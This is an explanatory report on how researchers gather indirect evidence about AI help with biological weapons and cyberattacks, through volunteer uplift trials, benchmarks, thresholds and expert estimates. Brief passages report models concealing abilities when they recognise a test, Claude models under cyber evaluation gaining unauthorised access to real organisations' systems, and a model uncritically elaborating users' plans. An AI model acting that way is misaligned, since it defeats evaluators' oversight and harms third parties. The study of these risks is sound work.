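# Evidence for AI hazards that cannot be tested directly: uplift studies, proxy tasks, capability thresholds and expert elicitation

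## Why can some AI hazards be studied only indirectly?

General-purpose AI systems, the chatbots and software agents that run on large language models, can answer expert technical questions, write and run computer code, and work through long tasks with little supervision. Because of these abilities, governments and developers worry in particular that a system might help a person make a biological weapon, or that it might attack computer networks with no human directing it. Nobody may let either happen to find out how serious the hazard is, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as trials with volunteers on harmless tasks, test questions, simulated networks and expert estimates. Companies use this evidence to decide whether to release a model and with what protections, and regulators and judges have begun to ask how much it proves.

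### What rules out a full demonstration

Testing some AI hazards directly would be unethical because the test itself could cause serious harm. If volunteers tried to make a weapon and succeeded, the experiment would produce a weapon. Attacking a hospital's network to learn whether a model could do it would endanger patients.

Legal risks and secrecy also limit direct study of some hazards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science prepared for governments, researchers who study AI help with weapons development, or publish such a study, may unintentionally break national security laws. They may also violate the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some findings are "information hazards", knowledge that can do harm once shared, and governments often classify what they know about other states' use of AI. *The Singapore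 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that a test method for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could also be too sensitive to share.

*The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, points out that the more closely a test follows a real threat, the stronger the case for keeping its questions private. The most relevant tests are therefore often the hardest for outsiders to check.

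Even a real attack might not settle whether AI gave the attackers a capability they lacked, because investigators would have to show that the attack would not have happened without AI. SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who almost had the ability already and got a little extra help. Lesser incidents raise the same difficulty. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This suspected misuse is not evidence of what those scientists could have done without Claude.

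### From a test result to expected harm

All the substitutes for a demonstration depend on the same chain of inference. A researcher first measures a result on a safe task. The inference goes from that result to what the model or a person using it can do, then to what a real attacker would achieve, and finally to expected harm (the size of the damage weighted by its probability). Decision-makers mostly care about expected harm, but researchers collect their data on the safe task.

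An invented trial shows how each step can go wrong. Suppose 200 volunteers with no laboratory training try to grow a harmless bacterium. Half can use only the internet, and the other half can also use an AI model. In the first group 30 of the 100 volunteers succeed, and in the second 45 do.

The estimate that the model makes novices about 50% more capable is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain running from about 2 to about 28 percentage points. The volunteers may also not have used the model to its full ability. SecureBio regards test scores as typically a lower bound on ability, because better instructions, extra tools or further training can raise a model's performance, and because a model may recognise a test and conceal what it can do. Scores can also overstate ability, for instance when the answers to a test have leaked into the model's training data. The model tested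 may also be old. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) records a complaint from an expert roundtable in June 2025 that research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and used models created in 2022.

Even if the claim about ability holds, a figure from one group of volunteers does not apply to every kind of attacker. The volunteers had a working laboratory, lawful supplies and no reason to hide. An attacker might have none of these advantages, or might have far more skill and patience than a volunteer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of attacker for this reason. People acting alone mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but are still limited by their expertise and by the physical work. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so the same information helps them more.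 States start from a high level and may gain little in relative terms, although a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms.

The final step, from attackers to harm, needs facts that no laboratory trial can supply. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, worked through it for one scenario, a lone attacker or very small group who engineers a virus to start an epidemic. The model has six inputs:

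- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share of them who could make the virus
- the share whom the authorities or other obstacles would stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the share of attacks that would grow into an epidemic
- the deaths that would follow

Righetti then supposed that, in a trial, AI had raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus of a certain complexity by 10 percentage points, and that AI could also help draw up a workable plan of attack. Without new safeguards, the estimated annual probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

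These figures are very uncertain. The 90% range for the higher probability runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record at prediction, reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, with medians that rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. These medians are fairly close to Righetti's figures, but the experts and forecasters gave their estimates while reviewing those figures, so the agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. Even a flawless trial would determine only one of the six inputs, the share of people who could make the virus. The number of people who would try is at least as important, and estimates of it come from case histories and judgement.

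### Four substitutes, one of which is not evidence

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. An uplift study, such as the invented trial above, measures this by experiment, comparing people who have the system with similar people who do not. A proxy task is a safe task that researchers measure in place of the dangerous one. It may be a harmless laboratory exercise or a set of benchmark questions, which a model can answer without volunteers. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining numerical judgements from specialists or forecasters. Researchers usually use it to fill gaps that experiments leave, as in Righetti's model.

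Cost strongly affects which of these methods people use. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a large enough uplift study costs millions. A developer can run a benchmark on every new model but might run a large trial only once a year, and the model tested may already have a successor by the time the results are available.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, described in advance, at which a developer or a law requires stronger protection. Uplift studies, proxy tasks and expert elicitation provide evidence about what a model can do, whereas a threshold is a decision rule that sets what to do if the model has a certain ability. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not exclude the possibility that the models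 would help novices make weapons. The companies had not shown that a model had reached the threshold.

### Compared with what, and true of whom

An uplift figure can be interpreted only against a counterfactual baseline, which is what people can already achieve without the AI system, usually with internet access alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) counts only the increase over other publicly available research and tools as material uplift (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Under this definition, a model that repeats a textbook provides no material uplift to someone who can find that textbook.

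Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that studies compare people using ordinary tools, the model alone, and people using the model. They measure uplift as the ratio U = HAI / H, where HAI is people's performance with AI and H is performance without it. In the invented trial, U is 45/30, or 1.5. If nobody succeeds without AI, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. The ratio is easy to read but can mislead on its own. A rise from 1 success in 100 to 5 gives U = 5, while a rise from 40 to 80 gives U = 2 but adds ten times as many successes.

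It is also getting harder to keep AI out of the internet-only group. So much everyday software now includes AI features that participants in this group may get AI help without looking for it, a problem SecureBio says trials must address. Measured uplift would then shrink even though the model had not become safer.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) contrasts it with internal validity, which concerns whether the test measured the ability properly. The invented trial has internal validity if the AI model caused the 15 extra successes, and it has external validity to the extent that something similar would happen with other people, a harder procedure or no lawful supplier.

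Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to test external validity. Researchers would score tasks on many features to measure how similar they are, and would trust a proxy only after it had predicted results on similar tasks reasonably well. As an example of a standard, they give an R² above 0.25 on new data, meaning the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in the results. This would be much better than guessing, but researchers still could not check the most important step, from the proxy to the weapon itself, because nobody can collect a score on the weapon.

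### Two errors and two rules of proof

A decision-maker who relies on such evidence can raise a false alarm about a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. False alarms can lead to strict safeguards that block legitimate biological research or keep AI tools from the people who defend computer networks. Repeated false alarms also reduce trust. Naturally occurring microbes often set off BioWatch, a United States programme to detect the release of biological agents in cities, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that this undermined confidence in the system and complicated the response.

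A missed danger could kill a great many people, so SecureBio and Vaccaro and colleagues both consider it a much worse error than a false alarm. Behavioural science guards mainly against false alarms, and Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to reverse that priority. They propose samples large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, with the customary 5% risk of a false alarm. Strictly, those numbers make the two errors equally likely and do not favour caution. Much also depends on which effect counts as the smallest of concern. Their example is a fivefold gain (U = 5), and a study planned around that could easily miss a doubling. Their other recommendation seems to me to avoid this weakness. They say a study that finds no significant difference should count as evidence of safety only if a further test shows that any effect lies within limits set in advance.

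The burden of proof is the duty to prove a claim, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for a decision-maker to accept the claim. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that raises novices' success rate by more than 10 percentage points. The invented trial found a gain of 15 points, with a plausible range from 2 to 28. At 95% confidence, the developer can't show that the gain is below 10 points and the regulator can't show that it is above 10, so whichever of them has the burden of proof loses. If the standard were only "more likely than not", a regulator with the burden of proof would succeed, because the best estimate is above 10 points.

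These rules matter more than usual here because so many results are inconclusive. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Whoever has to prove a model harmless will therefore usually fail, which is one reason people disagree so sharply about how much evidence policy should require.

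### Why biology is harder to rehearse than hacking

A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so testers can rehearse most of it. They build a cyber range, an isolated, simulated network where attacks can run without harming anyone, and have the model attack it. When the concern is an attack without human direction, the test needs no human volunteers because the model is the attacker. However, a simulation may lack the disorder of a real network and the people defending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that most tests examine isolated skills rather than a complete attack.

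Realism makes these rehearsals more informative but also riskier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models being tested had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems.

Biology has no equivalent of the cyber range. A model can write a plausible answer, but someone must then carry it out with equipment and materials, on living things that vary from one attempt to the next. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) therefore separates knowledge-based uplift, which written exercises can measure, from uplift in hands-on work, and finds few public attempts to measure hands-on uplift in working laboratories.

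How much protection the physical work provides is disputed, and much of the argument concerns tacit knowledge, the skill and intuition that people acquire by experience and find hard to write down. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, October 2026) argues that the term lumps together very different things. It accepts that expert judgement takes years to acquire, but says that basic laboratory technique takes days or weeks, and it calls relying on inexperience a weak security strategy. It cites the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the school pupils who compete in biological engineering. These examples show that people can learn the basics, but most of those people had teachers, so the examples are weaker evidence about what someone could do alone and in secret.

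Experiments have not settled the dispute. In a 2025 trial by the research group Active Site, novices with AI did not succeed significantly more often overall than novices with the internet alone. Some observers took this as proof that tacit knowledge is a real barrier. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans attribute part of the result to bad advice from the models of the time, a problem that better models can fix.

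## What have trials with volunteers shown about help with biology?

The Active Site trial, the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners in a working biology laboratory, is central to the dispute about tacit knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) that 153 novices spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Only nine finished all the core tasks, five using the internet alone and four using AI as well. People have drawn very different conclusions from those nine successes.

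### How an uplift study works

The results of an uplift study apply most directly to people like its participants. Active Site advertised around Boston for adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four in five participants were undergraduates, and half were in a biological field. They were beginners in the laboratory, but many knew more biology than the average member of the public.

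Researchers then assign people to groups at random. If volunteers chose their own group, keen AI users might all join the AI group, and nobody could tell whether the AI or their enthusiasm had helped. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, and statisticians can calculate how large those are likely to be. In this trial, an independent statistician assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group.

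Both groups could search the web, watch videos and read textbooks and old forum discussions, but they could not ask anyone for help. The internet group was the counterfactual baseline, so Active Site blocked its access to AI tools, including the AI summaries that search engines now show. Four people in that group later reported occasionally using AI anyway, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions. The AI group could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with safety classifiers (automatic filters that block dangerous requests) turned off. If the filters had been on, a poor result might have been due to them rather than to limits in the models' knowledge.

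Researchers have to fix the main outcome in advance. Otherwise they could compare the groups on twenty measures and report whichever difference looked most striking. Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome before the sessions began. Anyone who dropped out counted as a failure. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one core task after the sessions had ended, but they did not yet know who belonged to which group, so they could not have picked a mark to suit either.

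Graders should not know whose work they are judging. Two couriers collected the volunteers' samples under code names, and staff mixed the two groups' samples before grading them. The volunteers inevitably knew whether they had access to AI, which may have affected their confidence or effort.

Most earlier trials tested only written work. In 2024 the research organisation RAND had small teams plan a hypothetical biological attack with or without a model, and OpenAI gave written tasks about creating a biological threat to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Neither study found a statistically significant gain from using a model. In OpenAI's study, accuracy on a ten-point scale rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Anthropic later ran similar trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the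 early controlled studies as finding limited evidence that AI added much to what the internet already offered. The models of 2024 are long out of date, and a good plan is weak evidence that its writer could carry it out.

### What the Active Site trial found

The volunteers worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. They could attempt each of the five tasks as often as they liked. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for all five tasks.

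| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. On that outcome, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (the risk ratio), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

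The trial's best evidence of uplift comes from the task of growing cells. Among everyone assigned to a group, the 14-point gap in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant (P = 0.025), with 80% of the AI group succeeding compared with 63% of the other group, and the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. These results deserve some caution because Hong and colleagues compared the groups on several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by luck.

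### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people succeeded at the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 in the other group. The difference is so small that chance could have decided which group did better. With one more success in the AI group, the two rates would have been almost identical. With two more, the AI group would have been ahead, with a risk ratio of about 1.2.

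The confidence interval shows the same uncertainty. If the true success rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, the interval is consistent with AI having lowered it to about 1.6% or raised it to about 17%. A policymaker would respond very differently to those two possibilities, and the trial's main outcome cannot rule out either.

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Outside forecasters also expected higher rates than the trial produced. So few people finished in either group that the power was much lower than planned. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If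 AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part, to have 90% power to detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The trial still provides some reassurance about very large effects. The upper end of the interval is 2.62, so the trial would pass the further test that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend if the limit were their fivefold gain, but would fail if the limit were a doubling.

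Hong and colleagues also fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that the effect is positive. For the core sequence alone, the estimate is 1.32. Pooling the tasks makes good use of the few successes, but the researchers decided on it after the fact, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis would. They conclude that AI probably gave a modest benefit, which seems a fair reading as long as readers keep in mind that the range also includes no benefit.

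People in the AI group also tended to get further before they stopped. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed every step but one. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had completed the first four, so an early lead carries over into later steps. Hong and colleagues allowed for this by analysing how far each person got, and estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. Partial progress matters for risk if people could have finished given more than eight weeks. The trial cannot show how many would have, and the one step where the AI group fell behind was the last step of DNA assembly, so its lead on that task did not last to completion.

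### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

DNA assembly was the only task on which fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. Each volunteer first had to pick the right pieces from a set of DNA pieces and choose a suitable method for joining them. A model ought to have been especially useful for these choices, because they can be made at a computer and need no laboratory skill.

On the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the correct ones, but only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to assemble the DNA. This made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

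Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the volunteers' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many volunteers had requested several pieces, including the correct ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate for the practical work could be as high as 41%.

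The recount greatly weakens the argument that the trial showed tacit knowledge to be a barrier, at least for this task. It does not establish that good advice would have doubled the number of successes. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or able, in which case the others would have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with perfect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how those others would have done at the bench. On the generous assumption that all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the internet group.

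Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the 2025 models handled badly worded questions much worse. They infer that a new trial could find more uplift. This is reasonable, since correct advice at an essential step is unlikely to lower the success rate. But correct advice at one step of one task does not establish a higher success rate over the whole sequence, where most people also failed to produce the virus, and only another trial can measure the gain.

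### Two smaller studies, in the laboratory and on screen

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States was too small to settle much. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use a version of ChatGPT. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT completed the procedure, compared with one without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

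The gap on the first attempt was 60% against 20%. Even if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that wide in AI's favour about one time in four. Staff also helped people who were stuck, which makes the final totals harder to interpret.

The Los Alamos team argues that people and laboratories vary too much for formal significance tests to make sense in uplift studies, and that researchers should concentrate on recording how people use AI and where they go wrong. Few statisticians would share this conclusion, but the team's own observations support part of it. In early sessions, a model's instructions to volunteers repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have, and a success rate would not reveal that kind of failure. The reanalysis of the Active Site notebooks also shows the value of detailed records. However, a regulator deciding whether uplift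 exceeds some limit needs an estimate with a known margin of error, which observation alone cannot supply. A large trial can provide both that estimate and a detailed record of how participants used AI.

AI has helped volunteers much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a collaboration between SecureBio and Scale AI, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 novices working on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

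The figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, but most readers will take "times as accurate" to mean a ratio of success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, so it was roughly three and a half times as high with AI. That is still a very large gain, and the interval is far from zero effect, but novices with AI got about five answers in six wrong.

The design was less tidy than Active Site's. Ten of the novices had no scientific background. They answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. This controls for differences in ability, because each person is compared with themselves, but it also means that all the results on written questions depend on ten people. The other 47 novices had scientific training and could program. Most did a single computing task, either with or without AI.

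Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had attempted. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had the internet but no AI, and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time.

This study is a useful comparison with the Active Site trial because its volunteers had access to many of the same models. With models of the same generation, novices improved greatly at answering questions but only slightly, if at all, at laboratory work. The difficulty of working by hand is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because choosing the DNA pieces was also done on a computer, and many Active Site volunteers got that wrong even with AI help. Part of the gap may arise because volunteers in the laboratory had to work out what to ask in the middle of a long project, while those in this study were given well-posed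 questions.

A long virology problem was an exception in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Novices with AI scored slightly lower on it than those without, 0.53 against 0.58. Everyone working on the problem had been given the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that finding the paper would have been the hardest part, so supplying it removed most of the help AI could have given. If they are right, a study that supplies too much of the relevant material will understate uplift.

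### Trials with trained biologists

All these volunteers were novices, whereas SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who are already nearly capable. Anthropic has run several trials with trained biologists, who did written work instead of laboratory work. It publishes the results in its system cards, the reports that accompany each new model.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorate-level training, but no expertise in weapons or defence, each had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for making a virus. Graders checked each protocol at 18 points where a single error would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such errors, and the 10 who used an older model, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Six others had only the internet and did significantly worse than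 the Mythos Preview group.

This is close to the reverse of the Active Site result. The uplift was statistically significant, but no protocol would have worked, because a single critical error ruins the procedure and even the best protocol had two. All but two of the protocols had at least four. The drop in average critical errors from 6.6 to 4.3 could still matter for someone able to find and correct the remaining errors through trial and error, which trained biologists are the most likely to manage. Anthropic had decided to regard an average below 1.8 as notable.

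The same system card shows why trials with ten people per group cannot reliably rank models released a few months apart. In an earlier trial of the same kind, biologists using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. Anthropic points out that the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, but with groups this small, chance is just as plausible an explanation.

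In another trial reported there, ten biologists with similar training used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Outside experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. They also noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on users' unworkable ideas without questioning them.

By June 2026, according to the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had tested five teams of three, each with a biologist, a specialist in practical operations and an expert user of AI. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages of the planning, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic describes no internet-only group, so the only measure of uplift is the teams' impressions, and people can easily misjudge how much a tool has helped them.

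In a defensive exercise described in the same system card, six biologists each worked with an AI expert to design a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which submissions came from specialists.

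Anthropic takes these results to mean that AI largely makes up for missing specialist knowledge. That may be true, but every team had AI, so the exercise cannot show how large the gap between specialists and generalists would have been without it, and on this problem it may have been small. The graders of the first exercise estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, compared with the 16 hours the teams spent. That estimate is an informed guess, because there was no control group to measure the baseline.

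Studies also differ in the baseline they use. Anthropic's April system card defines uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, when models were much weaker. Fixing the date keeps the baseline from shifting as more AI appears on the internet. The Active Site trial instead used the internet of 2025 without its AI tools as the baseline, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

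### Do novices or experts gain more?

The evidence on whether models help experts or novices more is limited and mixed. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts' accuracy rose more than the students', though neither gain was significant. But several of the specialists who probed Mythos Preview for Anthropic concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least. One of them cautioned that people are also worst at noticing the model's mistakes outside their own field, so the help may only seem greater. Later testing of Mythos 5.1 supports this suspicion. Users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried the errors into their plans.

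Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. A novice who starts near zero can improve many times over and still be far from success, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues. An expert may improve only a little in relative terms but go from failing to succeeding. For estimating harm, the number of people who make that change matters more than the average improvement. Trials in which biologists write protocols cannot measure this number, because nobody carries out the protocols.

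Laboratory trials with experts would address this directly, but they are harder to run. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had a researcher among the trial's senior authors. The group says that experts are harder to recruit than students, that success is difficult to define when the task is original research rather than an established procedure, and that research closer to real danger needs stricter oversight. METR argues for starting pilot studies now because the methods will take time to develop.

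### Would better users get more out of AI?

Active Site's volunteers often used AI poorly, so the trial's results may partly reflect the students' skill with AI rather than the models' abilities. The volunteers had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph of an experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone on computer-based tasks often outscored novices using them. In Anthropic's protocol trial, five attempts by Mythos Preview with no human involved averaged 4.0 critical errors, about the same as the biologists who used it. If people add nothing to a model's work, or make it worse, their results understate what the model can do.

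A trial should include human clumsiness with the tools if it is meant to measure what an average novice can do today, because real attackers are human too. This argument is less persuasive for estimating risk, since the person of concern is unusually determined and could spend months learning to use the tools well. METR adds that outsiders may build software that makes a model easier to use, so a model can become more helpful after its release without itself changing.

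More practice with AI might not have helped the Active Site volunteers much, however. Those who used AI most were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, the volunteers with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Watching someone perform a technique may teach it better than reading an explanation, in which case volunteers would need a different kind of tool rather than more skill with AI.

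The trial's conditions could also have made success too easy. Active Site provided the laboratory and all the materials, and split the work into separate, sometimes simplified tasks that nobody had to combine into one project. But the volunteers had at most 156 hours, while an attacker might have years. It is unclear whether, on balance, these differences would make the uplift from AI larger or smaller in real life. The result is best read as a measurement of what AI added for students in a well-stocked laboratory over one summer, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

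### Speed, cost and the case for repeating the trials

Four new leading models came out during the Active Site trial, and the volunteers gained access to some of them partway through. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then its results applied to an earlier generation of AI. The reanalysis suggests that the difference between generations can be large at the steps where people failed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, still described the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed.

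METR proposes running trials regularly, perhaps twice a year at first. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they cannot wait for a trial of each one. Each trial would cover several models, and developers would keep using benchmarks for releases between trials. The trials would show whether the benchmarks were still a good guide to what people can do in a laboratory.

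The proposal would cost less than one might expect. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, while METR puts the cost of one leading virology benchmark at about $0.4 million and that of another biology benchmark at $2.9 million. SecureBio's estimates suggest a wider gap between trials and benchmarks. Benchmarks are also easier to repeat, but METR argues that models now overtake experts on most biology benchmarks within months, after which a score can no longer show that a model is safe. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap.

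METR thinks finding the right people is harder than finding the money. Setting up the Active Site trial took four people more than a year, although a second trial should be quicker because the tasks and procedures now exist. Before 2025, experts disagreed about how many novices could do this work without AI. Researchers can now use the trial's rate of 6.6% to decide how many volunteers they need. At that rate, they will need either far more people than Active Site recruited or a main outcome that more volunteers can reach.

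The Los Alamos team would prefer instead that a consortium run one or more large trials to find out exactly where AI helps people and where it misleads them. The consortium would then build tests of those situations that could be run on any new model. This would be faster than repeating the trials, but the tests would need updating as people learned to use AI in new ways, and only further trials could show when that had happened.

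METR says its proposal for trials every six months makes sense only where a developer can still strengthen a model's safeguards after release, and where the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A developer can strengthen the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot take back a model that people have downloaded, so in that case the evidence would have to come before the release.

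## What do benchmark scores and usage records show about biological capability?

Because developers cannot run a laboratory trial for every model, most published evidence about biological ability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers can mark the same way each time. On one demanding test of practical virology, a leading model outscored most specialists in 2025, and by April 2026 two models had outscored every specialist who took it. It is much harder to say what such scores mean for someone trying to cause harm. Companies also keep records of what people ask their models to do, and in September 2026 Anthropic published five cases involving biology.

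### How a benchmark stands in for laboratory skill

The Virology Capabilities Test, by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, measures whether a model can solve practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as working out why an experiment failed. It has 322 questions, often with images. SecureBio chose methods relevant to both medicine and misuse, and left out openly hazardous material.

A score on such a test means little without a human comparison. According to *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*, expert virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, scored 43.8%. o3 still got more than half the questions wrong, but it did better than 94% of the experts when compared with each one on questions from that expert's specialties.

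The experts' average is so low partly because a test-taker has to pick out all the correct statements in a multiple-response question to score. Suppose every question had five statements, and a virologist judged each one correctly 74% of the time. If the judgements were independent, the virologist would get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). On the same assumptions, o3's score corresponds to judging about 85% of the statements correctly. o3 was clearly ahead, but scoring twice as high doesn't necessarily mean it knew twice as much.

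Other widely used tests are further from laboratory work. FutureHouse's *LAB-Bench*, published in 2024, has 2,457 questions on research tasks such as finding information in papers and databases. In one part, the model must find errors that the question writers inserted into published procedures. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) object that an attacker could look up the correct procedure. They criticize the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark more strongly, saying that its 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology often remind them of a science quiz. They consider the virology test much more informative than either benchmark.

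### What models score now

In April 2026, SecureBio ran four of its own question-based tests on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the filters on biological content switched off.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, with images | 52.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% |
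| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work on viruses of special concern | 64.7% |
| World Class Bio | Rare knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 53.2% |

GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on all four tests, except for one person who had answered only two of the World Class Bio questions. On the virology test, it scored only about eight points higher than o3 had a year earlier, but that was enough to pass the 6% of experts whom o3 had not. The models still get nearly half the questions wrong, so they can improve, but there are no longer any higher human scores to compare them with. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

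The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, writes its own questions and keeps them private, which makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers in training. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the best models scored up to 60% higher, in relative terms, than biologists with doctorates on open-ended questions. The biologists scored 38%, so the best model scored about 61%. On questions about fixing failed experiments, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, which works out at a little over 80%. Models also began to beat experts at interpreting photographs of laboratory work in mid-2025.

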